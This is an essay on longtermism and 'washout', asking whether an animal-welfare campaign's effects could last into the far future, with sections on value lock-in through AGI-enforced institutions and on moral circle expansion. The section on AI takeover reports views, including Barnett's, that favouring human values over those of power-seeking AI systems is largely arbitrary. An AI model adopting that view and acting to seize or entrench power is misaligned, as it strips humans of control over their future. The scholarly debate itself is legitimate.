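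The model is less encouraging for attempts to change values. Tarsney expects r to be higher for them, since a later generation can fairly easily reverse a change in values, or make it after an earlier generation has failed to. At the simple model's 1% rate, a campaign's effect would shrink by a factor of about 23,000 before what he counts as the far future began. Like Tomasik, he sets harmful side effects aside and assumes that the intervention helps, so his model can't show whether a campaign would do more good than harm.

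### Schwitzgebel's three arguments

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can be justified in believing that an act available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He uses "washout" to cover both fading and cluelessness, so his arguments need to be considered separately.

His *infinite* argument starts from the possibility that the universe lasts forever and that new galaxies occasionally form by chance. Raising your hand today would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and ∞ − ∞ has no defined value. Even if you give this picture only a 0.1% chance, the expected value of raising your hand is undefined, because an average with an undefined part is undefined. By this reasoning, we can't even use expected value to choose between giving a million dollars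 to charity and using it to burn down a neighbour's house.

Infinite cases are as much of a problem for near-term choices as for long-term ones, and they have nothing to do with whether changes in values fade. Anyone who uses expected values has to set them aside somehow, and Schwitzgebel does so by counting only finitely many consequences. He says that a longtermist who stops counting at, say, the heat death of the universe has conceded that ignorance can justify a cutoff, and may have to accept an earlier one. That's fair, but he still has to show that our ignorance is just as deep at the earlier date.

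Schwitzgebel tries to do this in the *cluelessness* argument. Its premises are that people can tell equally plausible stories about why an act would help or harm the world over a billion years, and that nobody has a good way to choose between them. For example, suppose humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction per century. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 13.3%. Now suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but scares the survivors into reducing the risk to 1.9% per century. The chance of lasting becomes 0.95 × 0.981<sup>100</sup>, or 14.0%, so the war improves humanity's prospects. He thinks this story is no worse than the ones longtermists tell about funding research on extinction, though he isn't recommending a war.

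I think it is worse. It is an argument against long-lasting influence, but it requires the survivors to stay frightened for 10,000 years. If they forget the lesson after a thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting falls to 12.7%, and humanity would have been better off without the war. The advantage also vanishes if the risk falls to 1.95% instead of 1.9%.

Richard Chappell criticised an earlier version of the argument in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a post on his blog Philosophy, et cetera. He finds the hoped-for lesson far-fetched compared with the obvious danger that civilisation never recovers, and points out that governments weren't investing seriously in pandemic prevention even after two years of a pandemic. More generally, he thinks we should presume that whatever increases humanity's wealth, knowledge and ability to solve problems is good for the long run, unless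 there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel replied in the comments that greater abilities include greater abilities to destroy ourselves, which is plausibly why the 21st century is more dangerous than the 17th. Chappell accepted that some technologies are dangerous, but said that these exceptions don't overturn the presumption.

Chappell has the stronger argument about nuclear war, but his presumption supports the animal campaign much less. He says himself that global development more obviously tends to snowball into greater benefits than animal welfare does. His list of things that are good for the long run includes moral progress, but a campaign counts as moral progress only if it changes values for the better.

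Even if both premises of the cluelessness argument are true, they don't show that near-term effects should decide what we do. Schwitzgebel suggests several ways to handle our ignorance. We could treat good and bad billion-year outcomes as exactly equally likely, so that they cancel, as in the case of the old lady. Or we could say that decision theory breaks down. But he suggests in a note that the nuclear war case may be an example of Greaves's complex cluelessness, and if it is, we can't justify assuming that the two sides cancel.

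His *negligibility* argument is about fading:

1. An act makes a difference in a billion years only if an unbroken chain of causes connects the two.
2. In each period there is a real chance that the chain breaks.
3. The possible benefits aren't large enough to make up for how unlikely the chain is to survive.
4. So the act's expected influence a billion years from now is negligible.

If the chance of a break is 50% per century, the chance that the chain survives ten million centuries is one in 2<sup>10,000,000</sup>. Schwitzgebel also considers a more optimistic case, in which humanity has a 1% chance of making itself and its good values secure within 10,000 years, and the chain then has only a 1% chance of breaking per million years. Its chance of surviving the billion years is then 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%, which must be multiplied by the initial 1%.

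Premise 2 is the weak point, because the tiny probability depends on being almost certain about the rate. Someone might be 99.9% sure that the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, but give a 0.1% chance to a rate of one in a billion per year. The probability of surviving a billion years is then about 0.04%, which is small but far more than one in 2<sup>10,000,000</sup>. In an earlier version of the argument, Schwitzgebel claimed that a 1% risk of extinction per century rules out a million-year future. Chappell made a similar objection to that version, replying that people scattered among the stars might escape any single disaster, and that even a modest chance of this keeps the stakes enormous. Schwitzgebel answered that a 1% chance of this might be reasonable, though he later wrote that he was still wavering.

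Premise 3 is harder to attack. In an election with ten million voters, each voter has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Schwitzgebel thinks a donor should assign a far lower probability to being responsible for a trillion extra good lives a billion years from now, since so many other people will live closer to that date and have plans of their own. A donor who disagrees needs to explain why today's choices have unusual influence, perhaps because a lasting lock-in of values is near.

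Someone who funds the campaign for its effects in the year 2400 can ignore most of this. Schwitzgebel thinks people should make humble guesses about the next thousand years, and should give acts no credit for effects beyond some point between a thousand and a billion years from now.

### How long laws and values have lasted

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has measured how long laws last, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). The paper uses a *regression discontinuity design* to compare policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, drawing on more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. A measure with 50.5% of the vote is about as popular as one with 49.5%, so any later difference between them is probably due to the result itself. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed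 would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Charities that campaign for new laws have often assumed that a victory only brings a law forward by about five years, which is a large underestimate.

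The gap was 40 points after 100 years, but it shrank mainly in the first few decades, as narrowly defeated measures passed at a later attempt, and then levelled off. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied referendums on land conservation and also found supporters trying again, with about 0.5 more referendums in places where one had barely failed. A steady loss of about 0.9% a year, close to the rate in the simple model, would produce the same gap after 100 years, but because the actual loss came mostly early, a law that survives its first decades may last much longer than a constant rate suggests.

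Freitas-Groff attributes this to people losing interest in an issue once the vote is over, and found no sign that a law wins people over after it passes. This is encouraging for someone who wants a constitutional clause protecting future generations, but it is hardly evidence that a change in people's values would last.

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) study values more directly. In their model, people can either copy someone from the previous generation or learn which of two actions suits present conditions, which lowers their payoff. Copying works well only if conditions haven't changed. Suppose learning lowers the payoff by half of what the right action is worth. If there is a 10% chance of a shock between generations, about 89% of people end up copying, but if the chance is 40%, only a third do.

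To test this idea, Giuliano and Nunn calculated how much the climate varied across seventy 20-year generations, from the year 500 to 1900, and matched the results to the ancestors of people living today. People whose ancestors had lived with a less stable climate thought tradition less important. Practices such as cousin marriage and polygamy also persisted less in their countries. Among children of immigrants living in the same American city, those with ancestors from less stable climates were less likely to speak their traditional language at home or marry within their group.

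There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis of individuals in *Understanding cultural persistence and change* and found several major mismatches between the regressions the article describes and the code behind them. A published correction dealt with only some of these, and once the code matched the article, the relationship looked "more nuanced". The second reason applies to studies of this type in general. Neighbouring peoples tend to share a climate, a religion and much of their history, so a hundred countries provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests, and a strong correlation can appear by chance. Comparing immigrants within one city removes the influence of where they live now, but their ancestors may still have been neighbours.

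The study is about *when* culture persists, and it doesn't give the donor a rate of decay. Its introduction includes examples of both persistence and change. According to other researchers, anti-Semitic attitudes persisted in German towns for 600 years, though less so in towns that were open to trade. But the Puritans who settled Providence Island in the early seventeenth century abandoned their traditional values for slavery and privateering, and the people of Tikopia in Polynesia gave up their customs for European ones within a generation.

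Vallinder's chapter *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), helps explain why it is difficult to change values lastingly on purpose. Groups with different customs compete through war, migration, birth rates and imitation, so a value that puts its holders at a disadvantage tends to die out. A value that gives them a large advantage will probably spread without any help. The economist Robin Hanson expects concern for the distant future to prevail eventually, because people who plan further ahead will gain more influence over the future. If so, promoting that concern only makes it prevail sooner, although Vallinder notes that this could still reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime.

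The donor therefore needs to promote a value that can survive competition but wouldn't have won anyway. Such values may well exist. People tend to copy whatever is most common around them, which can keep groups different for a long time. This tendency would help concern for animals last once most people shared it, but until then it works against the campaign.

### From centuries to longer spans

We can use records covering a century or two to estimate whether ordinary changes disappear at nearer 1% or 10% a year, but not to establish whether any change meets Tarsney's conditions. Following 800 policies since 1900 gives fewer than 100,000 policy-years. If each policy had a one-in-a-million chance of reversal every year, we would expect about a tenth of a reversal in the whole sample, so we couldn't distinguish that rate from one in a billion.

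The policies also belong to a single country, whose collapse would end nearly all of them at once. Even if the chance of collapse were 1% each year, there would be a 30% chance of seeing none in 120 years. And if conditions change faster in future than they did between 500 and 1900, Giuliano and Nunn's model implies that people will rely less on tradition.

A change can also outlast its benefits. In the same model, a tradition continues as long as people copy it, but after a shock it is as likely to be wrong as right, so copying it is worth nothing on average. A law that gives every hen access to open fields might be good for hens now and terrible for them once wild birds carry a deadly disease. Tarsney has a similar worry that if civilisation as a whole drifts between good and bad institutions and moral norms, keeping it going might be worth almost nothing in expectation, though he doubts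 that the good and bad periods would balance so closely.

For the donor, a durable change may even be worse than a brief one. Suppose a new attitude does one unit of good a year for 100 years, then conditions change and it does a fifth of a unit of harm a year. If it dies out after the first 100 years, it has done 100 units of good. If it lasts 1,100 years, it also does 200 units of harm, for a net 100 units of harm.

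## Lock-in and whether its direction can be foreseen

In the simple model, where new attitudes fade at 1% a year, the donor's campaign produces about 100 years' worth of better attitudes in expectation. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that something fixes those attitudes in place for a million years, that adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 years. The expected total rises to about 1,100 years, roughly 90% of which comes from a case that almost certainly won't happen.

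This total counts every year as equally good, but the lasting attitudes might be either fully good or equally bad. If the donor gives the good version a 60% chance, the campaign's expected value is 100 + 1,000 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 300. At 40%, it is −100. The donor therefore has to tell a 60% chance from a 40% chance in a situation nobody has ever observed.

### What counts as lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most widely used definition of *lock-in* in *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of society is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run future before then and much less afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. *Global value lock-in* occurs when powerful actors, who until then might have adopted any of many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely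 that any of them will adopt others.

Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. Suppose any of ten moral codes could govern the world a million years from now, and after a great war only two still have a real chance. The war was a lock-in event even if society then swings between those two codes forever. *What is lock-in* includes some stricter definitions. Under one, a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, by Riedel, requires a single decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values never change.

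Under all these definitions, the possibilities that remain could be good or bad. The uncertainty also shrinks only after lock-in, but the donor has to pay for the campaign beforehand.

### MacAskill's requirements

The philosopher William MacAskill sets a more demanding test in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that an effect escapes washing out only if:

1. it could easily have failed to occur, had history gone differently;
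2. it will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime;
3. it changes how valuable we should expect future civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

Societies have always kept changing, which seems to count against the second requirement. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly until it settles in a slot. Past rulers couldn't stop their societies from changing because they died, couldn't choose the next generation's values and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, to remove all these limits.

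A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last could train an AGI to understand and enforce it. The government could give the AGI authority over police and military robots, and store copies in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. As the working copies learned new things, officials could reload the original to check that the others still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to Americans summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

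Powerful people might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into software in the 1950s, his copies could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and they might still be there. Rulers who do die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and a dictator whose subjects were designed to support him wouldn't need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents might design their children's moral views. Moral progress could then stop, if it depends partly on new generations growing up to disagree with old ones.

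Adults may also be able to edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence. Someone else could adopt a desire to obey a religious teacher, along with a desire to keep that desire.

Fewer events would also disrupt rulers' plans. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention could upset the existing order, and a single world power would have no rivals to overthrow it. Even with many powers, borders could freeze under *defence-dominance*, where territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not for star systems, because an attacker would have to move its forces across light years in view of the defender. Whoever settled a star first could then keep it. He also says in the Forethought collection that frozen borders wouldn't lock in values by themselves, since ideas could still spread across them.

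A world government would not need all of these technologies at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and use those 20 years to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power at each stage. Its chance of surviving 20 stages is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Because each stage is twice as long as the one before, 20 stages last more than ten million years. If the risk also halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The simple model gives a far lower chance of survival because it assumes the same risk every year.

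MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have reached escape velocity. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive and gain power for over 250 years, and if the United States wins the race to develop superhuman AI, it might build those values into institutions that AGI enforces. If he's right, a clause protecting future generations could last far longer than we would expect from the record of state referendums.

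People might also lock in beliefs without intending to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which AI systems learn people's beliefs, influence people in conversation and then learn from the results, until a population converges on false beliefs. It reports sudden but sustained drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. These drops fit the hypothesis, but we can't tell from a few years of data whether the loss would last for centuries.

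Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled a population whose norms change while its members use AI frequently, in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They found that value lock-in is a prominent risk when developers align AI systems with people's values in a way that doesn't adapt to such changes. If a developer who wants to shape the far future fixes a system's values, those values may last, but so may any mistakes in them. Letting the values adapt allows later generations to correct the mistakes, but also to undo whatever the developer got right.

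### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. For example, suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The variance falls by a third if, by 2100, people have good reason to put the chance of the better future at either 79% or 21%.

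He bases the estimate partly on how soon AGI could arrive. When he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. He also expects some rulers to use it to entrench themselves, because so many have tried to do so with cruder methods. In the thirteenth century, for instance, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

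The estimate assumes that we can recognise some outcomes as better than others. If we expected a future worth 50 whichever of two countries came to dominate the world, learning the winner wouldn't reduce the expected variance. The expected variance falls only if the news changes how good we expect the future to be. Anyone who doubts that we can rank such outcomes should therefore reject the figure of a third, however likely AGI is. Even if we accept the figure, we still have to work out whether a particular campaign makes the better outcomes more likely.

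### Hanson's criticism

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but after long competition the most common values are those that best help their holders compete.

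Hanson thinks immortality is far from enough to produce a takeover or stable values, because we can easily imagine immortals who go on competing. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software often changes too, even though people could in principle preserve it forever. He thinks the only scenario in the book that might work is "foom", in which one AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined, and he doubts that this will happen. He also expects that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

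The aliens hardly matter to a donor for whom a million years is more than enough. MacAskill's later essay explains stability better than the book does. An AGI-enforced constitution could check each new decision against something close to a perfect copy of its founders, which cities don't have. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, similarly suggests that a digital society could keep several copies of anything important and use them to reverse unwanted changes. Somebody must still want stability, but Karnofsky points out that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, whereas even a few years under a government that favours lock-in could make it permanent.

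Karnofsky agrees with Hanson that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He gives three ways in which it might end anyway:

- The first developer of advanced AI, a few months ahead of its rivals, could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology.
- The major powers could divide up the galaxy by agreement.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

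He says he is far from confident in this reasoning. Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the case for lock-in depends on most great powers agreeing to set up a lasting institution, which he considers utopian. His objection counts against the second route, but a country with a decisive lead wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

If competition doesn't end, Karnofsky expects the most productive and aggressive beings to populate most of the galaxy. We could then predict something important about far-future values, but the donor could do little to change them. The campaign would fail MacAskill's first requirement, because the far future would have had the same values without it. A takeover would allow more influence, since the lasting values would depend on who won and what the winner believed.

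Hanson also warns that precautions against lock-in could cause it. In the book, MacAskill hopes that humanity will spend centuries reflecting on what is good before it makes any irreversible choice, and he suggests rules to stop any one country from becoming too dominant. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce such a pause would also be strong enough to freeze values permanently, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. If Hanson is right, someone who funds such an authority to prevent lock-in may be making it more likely.

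### Do the mechanisms have a direction?

Schliesser points out that technology can be neutral between competing values. Writing preserved ideas for thousands of years without limiting which ideas people could express, and it greatly increased their variety. AGI might well reduce variety, because one government could use it to suppress everyone else's ideas, but that wouldn't determine whether the surviving ideas were good or bad.

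Most of MacAskill's mechanisms are neutral in this way. An AGI can enforce a cruel constitution as faithfully as a kind one, and copies of Stalin would last as long as copies of a saint. Designed children, edited minds and well-defended star systems would also preserve whatever values people gave them. These mechanisms help to show that an effect could depend on events this century and then last, which are his first two requirements, but they do much less to satisfy the third.

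Concentrated power is an exception. MacAskill argues that people who seize control of the world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator can also avoid arguments that would improve his moral views, and doesn't need to bargain with people who hold other values. These are reasons to expect a dictatorship to be worse than shared power, so reliably preventing one would have a foreseeable benefit. But they don't help us choose which values to spread among the people who share power.

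A sensible value can also turn out badly once an AGI enforces it. Suppose such a constitution includes the clause protecting people who will live in two hundred years, and the AGI interprets "people" exactly as the drafters did in 2026. If most beings in the far future are conscious computer programs, courts might have to sacrifice the programs' interests to those of a few humans for as long as the constitution lasts. An ordinary court could gradually reinterpret the word, as judges often do. Checking every decision against the original makes the clause last, but it also prevents this correction. Drafters could include a way to amend the clause, but their successors might use it to remove the protection.

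### The argument from AI takeover

Some longtermists work to prevent AI systems from taking control of the world, but doubt that anyone can foresee which human values would be best for the distant future. MacAskill thinks this combination is hard to defend. AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own growing civilisation, so a takeover mainly affects who runs the future. To think a takeover is bad for the long run, we have to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. MacAskill sees no strong reason why we could make that judgement and yet be unable to judge whether American or Chinese dominance of the world would be better.

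He makes a similar point about extinction. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation on Earth in the following hundreds of millions of years. Failing that, he gives aliens around a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of space. If we put both chances at exactly 50%, the chance that this part of space stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Preventing human extinction then has a quarter of the value it would have if nothing could replace us, assuming the replacements are as good as we are. If they would be a third better, preventing extinction would have no expected value, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, and if they would be better than that, it would do harm. So even the case for preventing extinction depends on how good our replacements would be compared with us.

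One reply is that AI takeover is an easier case. Someone who believes that AI systems feel nothing has a reason to think a civilisation made up entirely of them would be worthless, and this reason doesn't help anyone compare America with China. MacAskill allows that futures under human direction may be more similar to each other than to those under AI direction, but says they probably still vary dramatically in value. Even if they do, a large difference can be just as hard to foresee as a small one. His argument works against people who think all such comparisons are hopeless and still want to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the long run, but it doesn't show that anyone who can make one comparison can make the rest.

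Other people doubt both judgements. Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, expects even AI systems that don't share our goals to be conscious and to understand human moral concepts. He thinks favouring human values over theirs is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* raises the possibility that AI systems have better values than humans on average, but that the AI systems willing to seize power have worse values than the humans willing to do so. It then questions this, because willingness to seize power may depend more on respect for law and cooperation than on long-term goals. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that "human" and "AI" space colonisation are such broad categories, and could differ in so many ways, that it's unclear which would be better.

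MacAskill's argument can't persuade someone like DiGiovanni, because it starts from a belief that he doesn't hold. Doubting both judgements is consistent, but harder to accept in extreme cases. The doubter may have to say that we can't tell whether a million years under copies of a sadistic dictator would be worse than a million years under a tolerant democracy. He could agree that the dictator's torture would be terrible and still wonder what each government would do with the rest of the galaxy, where most of the consequences might be. Many people will find this doubt less convincing than doubts about America and China.

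Someone who is sure that the sadist's world would be worse can reasonably look for ways to prevent it. The donor's campaign probably won't decide whether a sadist or a democracy wins. It might change what the winners believe about animals, in which case its value depends on exactly what they come to believe.

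## How the sign can flip: the case of concern for animals

The donor hopes that whoever shapes the far future will care about animals, and that this will make the future better. Spreading concern for animals is a form of *moral circle expansion*, an increase in the number and kinds of beings that people give moral consideration. Jacy Reese Anthis, who used to publish as Jacy Reese, co-founded the think tank Sentience Institute to study how to bring about this expansion.

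### The case for a wider circle

Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, and Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue roughly as follows:

1. The far future may contain astronomical numbers of *sentient* beings, meaning beings that can have good or bad experiences.
2. Many of them will be at the mercy of more powerful beings, who will have reasons to exploit them.
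3. Powerful beings treat weaker ones better when they care about them.
4. People can widen the moral circle now, and the change may last.
5. So widening the circle is a good way to improve the far future.

The second premise relies mostly on humanity's record so far. Humans keep over 100 billion domestic animals, mainly chickens and fish. About 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, although 87% of American adults believe that these animals can feel pain roughly as well as humans can. Anthis expects factory farming to end because it is inefficient, but fears that something similar will replace it. For example, a company might run its asteroid mines with computer programs that can suffer but have no facial expressions to show it.

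The third premise seems nearly obvious. If Europeans had given full weight to the interests of Africans, they would have abolished the Atlantic slave trade much sooner. In support of the fourth, Anthis and Paez point out that the trade was still highly profitable just before Britain banned it in 1807, so a moral campaign can defeat strong economic interests. They also note that William Wilberforce, who led that campaign, helped found a society for preventing cruelty to animals.

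They expect people to keep caring about groups they have already accepted, but worry that the circle of moral concern will stop growing too early, so that people protect elephants and chimpanzees but never beings that seem strange to them. If AI then locks in those values, people may never come to care about the stranger beings.

Anthis tentatively prefers this work to research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers want), though he admits that technical research is probably easier than changing society.

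### A chain of two links

Let q<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the campaign raises concern for animals rather than lowering it, and q<sub>2</sub> the chance that more concern makes the far future better rather than worse. Suppose that the stakes, S, are the same size in every case and that the two chances are independent. The campaign does good if it raises concern and concern helps, or if it lowers concern and concern would have done harm. In the other two cases it does harm. Its expected value is therefore

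S × [q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub> + (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)(1 − q<sub>2</sub>) − q<sub>1</sub>(1 − q<sub>2</sub>) − (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)q<sub>2</sub>] = S × (2q<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2q<sub>2</sub> − 1).

If q<sub>1</sub> is 0.7 and q<sub>2</sub> is 0.55, this comes to 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.04 times the stakes. If q<sub>2</sub> is 0.45 instead, it comes to −0.04. Few people could say which value of q<sub>2</sub> is closer to what they believe about the far future.

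Better campaigning increases the size of the expected value without changing its sign. Raising q<sub>1</sub> from 0.7 to 0.9 doubles the expected value, from 0.04 to 0.08 or from −0.04 to −0.08.

Relaxing the assumptions can also change the answer. If concern that goes wrong does twice as much harm as concern that goes right does good, q<sub>2</sub> has to be above two thirds for more concern to be good in expectation. The two chances may also not be independent. Suppose advertisements about majestic wild animals persuade people more easily than advertisements about suffering, but lead to worse policies. Concern the campaign raises might then have a 52% chance of improving the future, while concern it destroys would have had a 62% chance. Overall, q<sub>2</sub> is still 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.55, but the campaign's expected value is now 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.24 = −0.044.

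The formula counts every failure as a reversal, but a campaign may simply have no effect, or concern may rise without changing anyone's behavior. Like Christiano's discount, these failures shrink the expected value but don't flip its sign.

### Concern or resistance

The best evidence about q<sub>1</sub> comes from trials of ways to change what people eat. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combines 41 randomised studies of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 participants. On average, the interventions reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were five meat meals a week, that would be about a third of a meal a week. Appeals to animal welfare reduced it by only 0.03 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowers the average for all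 the interventions to 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.033). So these trials don't show that such campaigns work, or rule out that they backfire slightly.

However, the trials measured what people ate, and the donor wants to change what people value. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of the difference. John thinks animals don't matter, but he is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks animals do matter, but finds it too much effort to change her diet. A campaign that led a million people to share Mary's views, but didn't change their diets, might be a great success by the donor's standards, yet a trial that measured diets would show no effect.

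There is also a little evidence about values. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* (2025), French university students pledged to eat less meat for a month. Their concern for animal welfare as a motive grew more than a control group's, and the difference remained three months later. This is mildly encouraging, but three months is a short time, and students who have just made such a pledge have a reason to say they care about animals. Advocates have been too hopeful about weak evidence before. According to *Beware Silver Bullets*, many of them considered leafleting one of the most effective ways to help animals in the early to mid 2010s, partly because the studies behind it relied on self-reported diets. Similarly, *Animal welfare has an evidence problem* argues that the evidence for three current favourites, including cage-free reforms, is limited and at worst suggests harm.

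None of these trials could detect organised resistance, because a farmers' union that saw the advertisements and lobbied for a law against them would affect the treatment and control groups alike. Green and colleagues suspect that changes to the way shops and restaurants sell meat could provoke a political and cultural backlash. Anthis accepts that a confrontational protest may put people off, but he expects little resistance to the basic idea. Nobody has told him that they like keeping their moral circle small, and he thinks most people's narrow circle is a casual habit rather than a deep value.

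He is probably right about the habit, but people may still fight for cheap meat or a family farm. A q<sub>1</sub> of 0.7 is a reasonable guess for a polite campaign, though no trial directly supports it.

### From hens to digital minds

Chickens may be a tiny minority of the beings in the far future. Much of the campaign's hoped-for benefit therefore depends on whether people who learn to care about hens will also care about *digital minds* (computer programs that can feel). Anthis and Paez think that caring about farmed animals may lead people to care about digital minds. They suggest, for example, that winning legal personhood for animals could make it easier to win the same status for artificial beings.

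They support this with psychological research showing that people who discriminate by species are also more likely to be prejudiced in other ways, and that those who see a sharp divide between humans and animals tend to show more racial prejudice. But these are correlations. Someone who dislikes hierarchy in general may reject racism and also care about pigs, without either attitude causing the other. If so, a campaign that changes people's opinion of pigs but not their general attitude to hierarchy won't affect how they see anyone else. Wilberforce's career is weak evidence for the same reason, since he may have been the sort of person who joins both causes.

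Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* questions the idea that moral concern forms a single circle. Beings can be distant from us in many ways, including species, location, time, intelligence, cuteness and what they are made of. One person may care about every animal alive today but hardly at all about the future, while another cares about all future humans and no animals. According to the post, these kinds of concern are still likely to go together to some extent. But concern for one kind of animal doesn't always extend to others. In the West, many people are disgusted by the idea of eating dogs but hardly think about the welfare of fish.

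If concern for animals fails to spread, the campaign mostly loses value without doing harm. It could do harm if people come to value animals *because* they are natural and living, and so look down on programs as mere imitations. DiGiovanni gives another possibility in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* (2025). A campaign to stun fish before slaughter might widen the moral circle, or it might make society more comfortable with exploiting other beings, and eventually with mistreating huge numbers of digital ones. He sees no clear way to weigh these two effects, and nobody has measured either.

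### What people who care about animals want

Even if the campaign works and more people come to care about animals, those people may still want things that are bad for animals. Baumann's example was support for preserving wilderness, and Vinding (2018), in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, quotes a similar remark by Tomasik. Many wild animals starve, fall ill or are eaten soon after birth. Several philosophers believe that suffering outweighs happiness in most of their lives, and if so, preserving a forest allows a great deal of suffering to continue.

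This worry is hard to dismiss because there are so many wild animals. Anthis and Paez cite an estimate of more than 10<sup>18</sup> insects and other tiny wild animals, about ten million for every domestic animal. A policy that increased their number by one part in ten million would add about as many animals as there are on all the world's farms. We don't know whether insects can suffer, or how much, but even a small chance that they can makes the effect on wild animals important.

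Anthis and Paez accept that protecting nature may often be incompatible with protecting the animals in it. They reply that a society with a wider moral circle would at least consider the animals' interests, even if it decided to leave nature alone. This is plausible if people have time to think. But *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* describes a future in which people fill the universe with parks and rainforests because they love nature, and reproduce the suffering found there. The post also expresses a wish to see such places, and suggests that people could build them without the suffering, but only with deliberate effort.

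Concern can also help large animals at the expense of small ones. If a cow yields as much meat as 200 chickens, someone who replaces beef with chicken out of sympathy for cows causes 200 deaths for each one avoided. Advocates call this the small animal replacement problem, and it is much worse when the replacement is shrimp or insects. In the diet trials, attempts to reduce only red and processed meat had a much larger effect, 0.25 standard deviations, but the trials didn't measure whether people ate more chicken and fish instead, which Green and colleagues think is likely.

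Many advocates reply that such harm is a temporary setback on the way to a kinder society. *Sentientia, Reversomelas, and the Small Animal Replacement Problem* (Buhler, 2025) describes two futures to show what this reply assumes. In both, most countries ban or severely restrict the farming of land animals, and the farming of fish, shrimp and insects booms. In Sentientia, people eventually extend their concern to these animals. They end most farming, make disease and starvation rare in the wild, and agree not to take animals into space. In Reversomelas, people say shrimp matter, but few do anything about it. They also keep more pets, partly because they have become more compassionate, and feed them insects. Nearly everyone believes the world has become much better for animals, and settlers take insect farms to other planets.

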